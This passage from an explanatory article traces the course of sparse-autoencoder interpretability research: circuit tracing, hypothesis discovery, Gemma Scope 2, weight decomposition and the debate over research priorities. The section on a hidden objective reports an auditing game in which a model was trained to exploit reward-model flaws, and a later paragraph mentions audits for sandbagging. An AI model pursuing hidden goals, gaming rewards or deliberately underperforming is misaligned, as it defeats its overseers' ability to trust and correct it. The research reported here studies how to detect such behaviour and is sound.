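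5. Remove the nodes and connections that have little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.

With attention fixed, a latent's score is the sum of its incoming connections. For example, a latent with the value 2 and a weight of 0.3 on the next latent contributes 0.6 to that latent's score. If another latent contributes 0.5 and an error term contributes −0.1, the score is 1.0.

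In one experiment, Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". In the graph, latents for Dallas activated latents for Texas, which combined with latents for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also contained a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. To check this in the original model, the researchers suppressed the Dallas latents. The Texas latents weakened, and the model output other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas latents with California latents from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model completed the prompt with "Sacramento".

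A commenter in the forum discussion *SAE vs. RepE* questioned another of these swaps, in which the researchers replaced Texas with China by multiplying the China latents by 8 and the Texas latents by −2. If the latents separated the two concepts cleanly, the commenter reasoned, setting the Texas latents to zero should have been enough. Lindsey and colleagues had noted that places other than US states needed stronger changes, and suggested that the latents for those places might fit less naturally into this circuit.

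The researchers judged that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They warn that even the successful examples capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The graphs also don't explain why attention moves information from one token to another. They still offer more than an SAE alone could, because researchers can use a graph to predict what will happen when they change the model, and then test that prediction.

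Outsiders could soon use the method. Two members of Anthropic's fellowship programme, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, wrote an open-source library for it, which Anthropic released. Neuronpedia later published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Google DeepMind and the companies Decode and Goodfire. Neel Nanda and Tom McGrath contributed.

### Finding concepts nobody had named

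In probing and steering tests, the researcher chooses a concept first and then looks for a way to detect or control it. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues that SAEs are better suited to finding concepts the researcher doesn't already know to look for. It points out that an SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information about a known concept than the original activation does, so it's unsurprising that ordinary probes outperform SAEs at detecting known concepts, but a probe can't produce a list of concepts to consider.

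One such task is hypothesis generation. Suppose a publisher wants to know what makes people click on headlines. A researcher can proceed as follows:

1. Train an SAE on embeddings of the headlines, which are vectors that each represent a whole text.
2. Find the latents whose values best predict the number of clicks.
3. Have a language model describe each of these latents.
4. Treat each description as a hypothesis, and test it on headlines that played no part in the first three steps.

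The SAE for headlines learned latents for protests, direct requests and cats, among others. An SAE trained on speeches in the US Congress had a latent for complaints about inaction and another for people named Katie or Kathryn.

Movva, Peng and colleagues had tested this method earlier in 2025. On artificial datasets, where they knew the right hypotheses, its F1 score was at least 0.06 higher than competing methods' scores. On real data, it produced about twice as many statistically significant findings and used a tenth to a hundredth of the compute of recent methods based on language models.

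Searching this widely produces false positives. If 1,000 latents have no connection with clicks, about 50 will still pass a test at the usual 5% level. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) therefore combines SAE concepts with statistical methods for testing many hypotheses at once.

This use avoids the hardest question about SAEs, which is whether a latent corresponds to anything in the language model. A hypothesis about headlines can be true even if the model that produced the embeddings doesn't use the concept, so success here is not evidence that SAEs explain models.

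Peng and colleagues don't claim their distinction is absolute, and they cite promising results with known concepts, including the work on choosing better latents for steering. Discovery also needs baselines, since Kantamneni and colleagues had found flaws in datasets with an SAE and then found the same flaws with an ordinary probe. In their survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly recommend starting with a supervised probe for a known concept, and consider an SAE more attractive when the same dictionary can help with many questions.

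### A model with a hidden objective

Discovery matters most for safety if a model has a goal that its developers don't know about. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic used an auditing game to test whether people could find such a goal. They taught a model about flaws in the reward models that score a language model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of those flaws, and it began to exploit others. Four teams who didn't know any of this had to work out what was wrong with the model.

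Three teams succeeded, using SAEs, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team failed; it could only talk to the model and had no access to its weights or training data.

The result is hard to credit to SAEs alone. The training data included documents describing the flaws, so a team could find the flaws by searching the text for suspicious subjects, without looking inside the model. A company auditing its own model would normally have the training data too. SAEs would have a clearer advantage if the data contained no such clues, for example because the goal had developed from many ordinary-looking examples, but the game didn't test that case.

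### Gemma Scope 2 and Neuronpedia

Nine months after lowering the priority of SAE research, Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a much larger set of SAEs covering all sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The project stored about 110 petabytes of data, about five times as much as the first Gemma Scope, and trained more than a trillion parameters in total. The company said it hoped researchers would use the tools to study unexpected behaviour, audit AI agents, and develop defences against jailbreaks, false statements and flattery.

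In its post *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the interpretability team repeats that fundamental research on SAEs is no longer a priority, but hopes the tools will be useful to others. A team can doubt that better SAEs would bring a breakthrough and still think that existing ones are worth sharing.

The release uses several remedies from the previous two years, including a Matryoshka loss to reduce absorption and a penalty to prevent latents from being active too often. Every SAE for a base model also has a version fine-tuned for the chat model, which the team had needed for its experiment on harmful requests. There are SAEs and transcoders for every layer, and cross-layer transcoders for the two smallest model sizes. The team recommends dictionaries of 262,000 latents, with 30 to 60 active per token, for most people who want to steer a model or explain a behaviour. The ARENA course was due to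 replace the 2024 SAEs in its teaching material with the new ones.

Neuronpedia hosts a demonstration of Gemma Scope 2 and has kept older sets of SAEs. In late 2026, its *GPT2-Small* page still had Joseph Bloom's SAEs from February 2024, along with those of Kissane and colleagues, OpenAI and Apollo Research. However, the site's main menu prominently featured newer tools, including Circuit Tracer, Assistant Axis, Natural Language Autoencoders and Jacobian Lens. A release dated November 2026 is called ICA Lens, apparently after independent component analysis, which Cunningham and colleagues had used as a baseline in 2023.

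### Decomposing weights instead of activations

Lee Sharkey had worked on SAEs since the experiments on artificial data in 2022, but his group later abandoned SAEs and began to decompose a model's weights instead. Garriga-Alonso writes in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* that the group abandoned SAEs for theoretical reasons concerning the nature of concepts in transformers.

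As the experiments on random transformers suggested, an SAE can find structure that comes only from the text. The weights are what training changed, and they determine what the model does with its input. Parameter decomposition tries to write them as a sum:

W = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ

The components should add up to the original weights, each should be simple, and the model should need only a few of them on any one input. If one component handles French grammar and another handles Python code, you could remove the Python component on French text without changing the output. Unlike a latent, which only indicates that French is present, a component is the part of the model that acts on it.

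Sharkey's group first tried this on toy models whose mechanisms it already knew. The approach has its own uncertain assumption, that a model's weights divide into simple parts that work separately. Newcomers also can't draw on years of shared dictionaries and tutorials, as they can with SAEs.

### Where some of the newcomers went

Nobody seems to have followed the people who took up SAEs as a group, so individual careers can show only what was possible.

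Bloom became Head of Model Transparency at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. According to his profile on the MATS home page, he works on loss of control, interpretability, and whether people can monitor what models are doing. His team has published a study of auditing games for sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly on a test. Bloom had trained his first public SAEs about two years earlier.

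Hoagy Cunningham, who led the 2023 paper from outside the large laboratories, went to Anthropic and is an author of the circuit-tracing paper on Haiku. Callum McDougall, who had written the public code for latent dashboards, is another author. He was also on the Google DeepMind team that reported the negative result, so he contributed to both sides of the argument in the same month.

Robert Krzyzanowski, who read latents for all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, appears on the MATS page under an organisation called Poseidon Research. His own text there describes him as an independent researcher working on interpretability and the transparency of training. Can Rager, who had a small grant when he worked on circuits made of latents, stayed closer to SAEs. Lamsiyah and colleagues list him as a co-author of a 2026 paper on whether SAEs capture concepts that form continuous shapes.

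These people are easy to trace because they succeeded. MATS chose its profiles to attract applicants, and author lists don't include people who left research. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni work in AI alignment, transparency or security, but that figure covers more than 527 people in many fields, with no separate number for those who worked on SAEs.

### Was too much effort spent on SAEs?

Google DeepMind's team had speculated that the field was somewhat over-invested in SAEs. *SAE vs. RepE* quotes a broader criticism by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher. He suggested that SAEs may be unreliable because concepts are spread too widely across a model, or because the model doesn't work with neat human concepts. He also wrote that a decade of interpretability research had produced almost no returns, and warned against prioritising mechanistic interpretability over other work.

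The claim of over-investment depends first on how much effort went in. The best estimate for 2025 is the equivalent of 50 to 100 people working full time on SAEs and related methods, which is a lot for a small field but not for AI research as a whole. Compute spending varied widely. Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher who co-wrote AxBench, estimates that retraining the first Gemma Scope SAEs would cost more than $200,000 in compute, not counting running Gemma and storing its activations. Bloom's twelve SAEs cost about $18, so most newcomers mainly invested time rather than money.

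Hendrycks prefers representation engineering to SAEs. This method looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to a trait such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens them. One of his arguments is that models often keep working after someone removes whole layers, so individual parts reveal little. But this argument is weaker against SAEs than against studying single neurons, because an SAE latent's direction is also a pattern across many numbers. The two approaches differ mainly in how they find the pattern. The person who started the forum discussion saw no reason to choose between them.

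Potts favours methods that test a hypothesis by changing the model's activations. He thinks researchers should have spread their effort over several approaches. In August 2024 he said publicly that the rush towards SAEs seemed premature because the method had no record of practical success. He often met junior researchers who thought SAEs were the only way to do interpretability. That is good evidence that the field was narrow, though Potts isn't neutral, since he helped develop competing methods. He acknowledges that those methods can also find structure in random networks.

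Even so, the same people might not have achieved more elsewhere. Training a probe takes little work, and a hundred more people doing it might soon have run out of useful things to try. Some newcomers chose interpretability because SAEs made it easy to start, and might otherwise have done no safety research. The argument that people over-invested in SAEs is strongest for established researchers, who could have run tests against baselines a year earlier and had the skills to work on something else.

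Researchers reused much of the code and many of the ideas from SAE research in other work, so not all of the effort was lost. Circuit tracing uses JumpReLU, transcoders and error terms, all of which researchers had developed or adapted for SAEs and the study of circuits. People who can collect activations, train a small network on them and check its results can also build a probe. Knowing how to revive dead latents is less useful outside SAE research. The effort also produced negative evidence about SAEs, since many of the people who tested them had first learned to build them.

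Potts also objects to how quickly opinion reversed. In his view, critical results from outsiders had carried little weight until influential SAE researchers expressed doubts, and then many people rejected the method altogether. He compares that rejection to giving up carpentry after learning that a jigsaw is only good for cutting curves.

Garriga-Alonso likewise calls the reaction an overcorrection. He says SAEs never helped his own research, which used small networks he could analyse by hand, but he still considers them the best attempt so far to break a language model's activity into concepts. He thinks the results on random transformers mainly show that automated descriptions are poor, and he expects the descriptions to improve. He also points out that error terms let researchers see when an SAE has missed something important, so an imperfect SAE can still be useful.

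He wants people to try more radical changes, such as using earlier tokens to decide which latents should be active, or choosing latents by reinforcement learning. These are reasons to keep some people working on SAEs, though they mostly concern what the method might become. His view also depends on the goal being to fully understand how models think, which he believes requires finding their concepts. Someone who only wants to detect harmful requests has less reason to wait for a better SAE.
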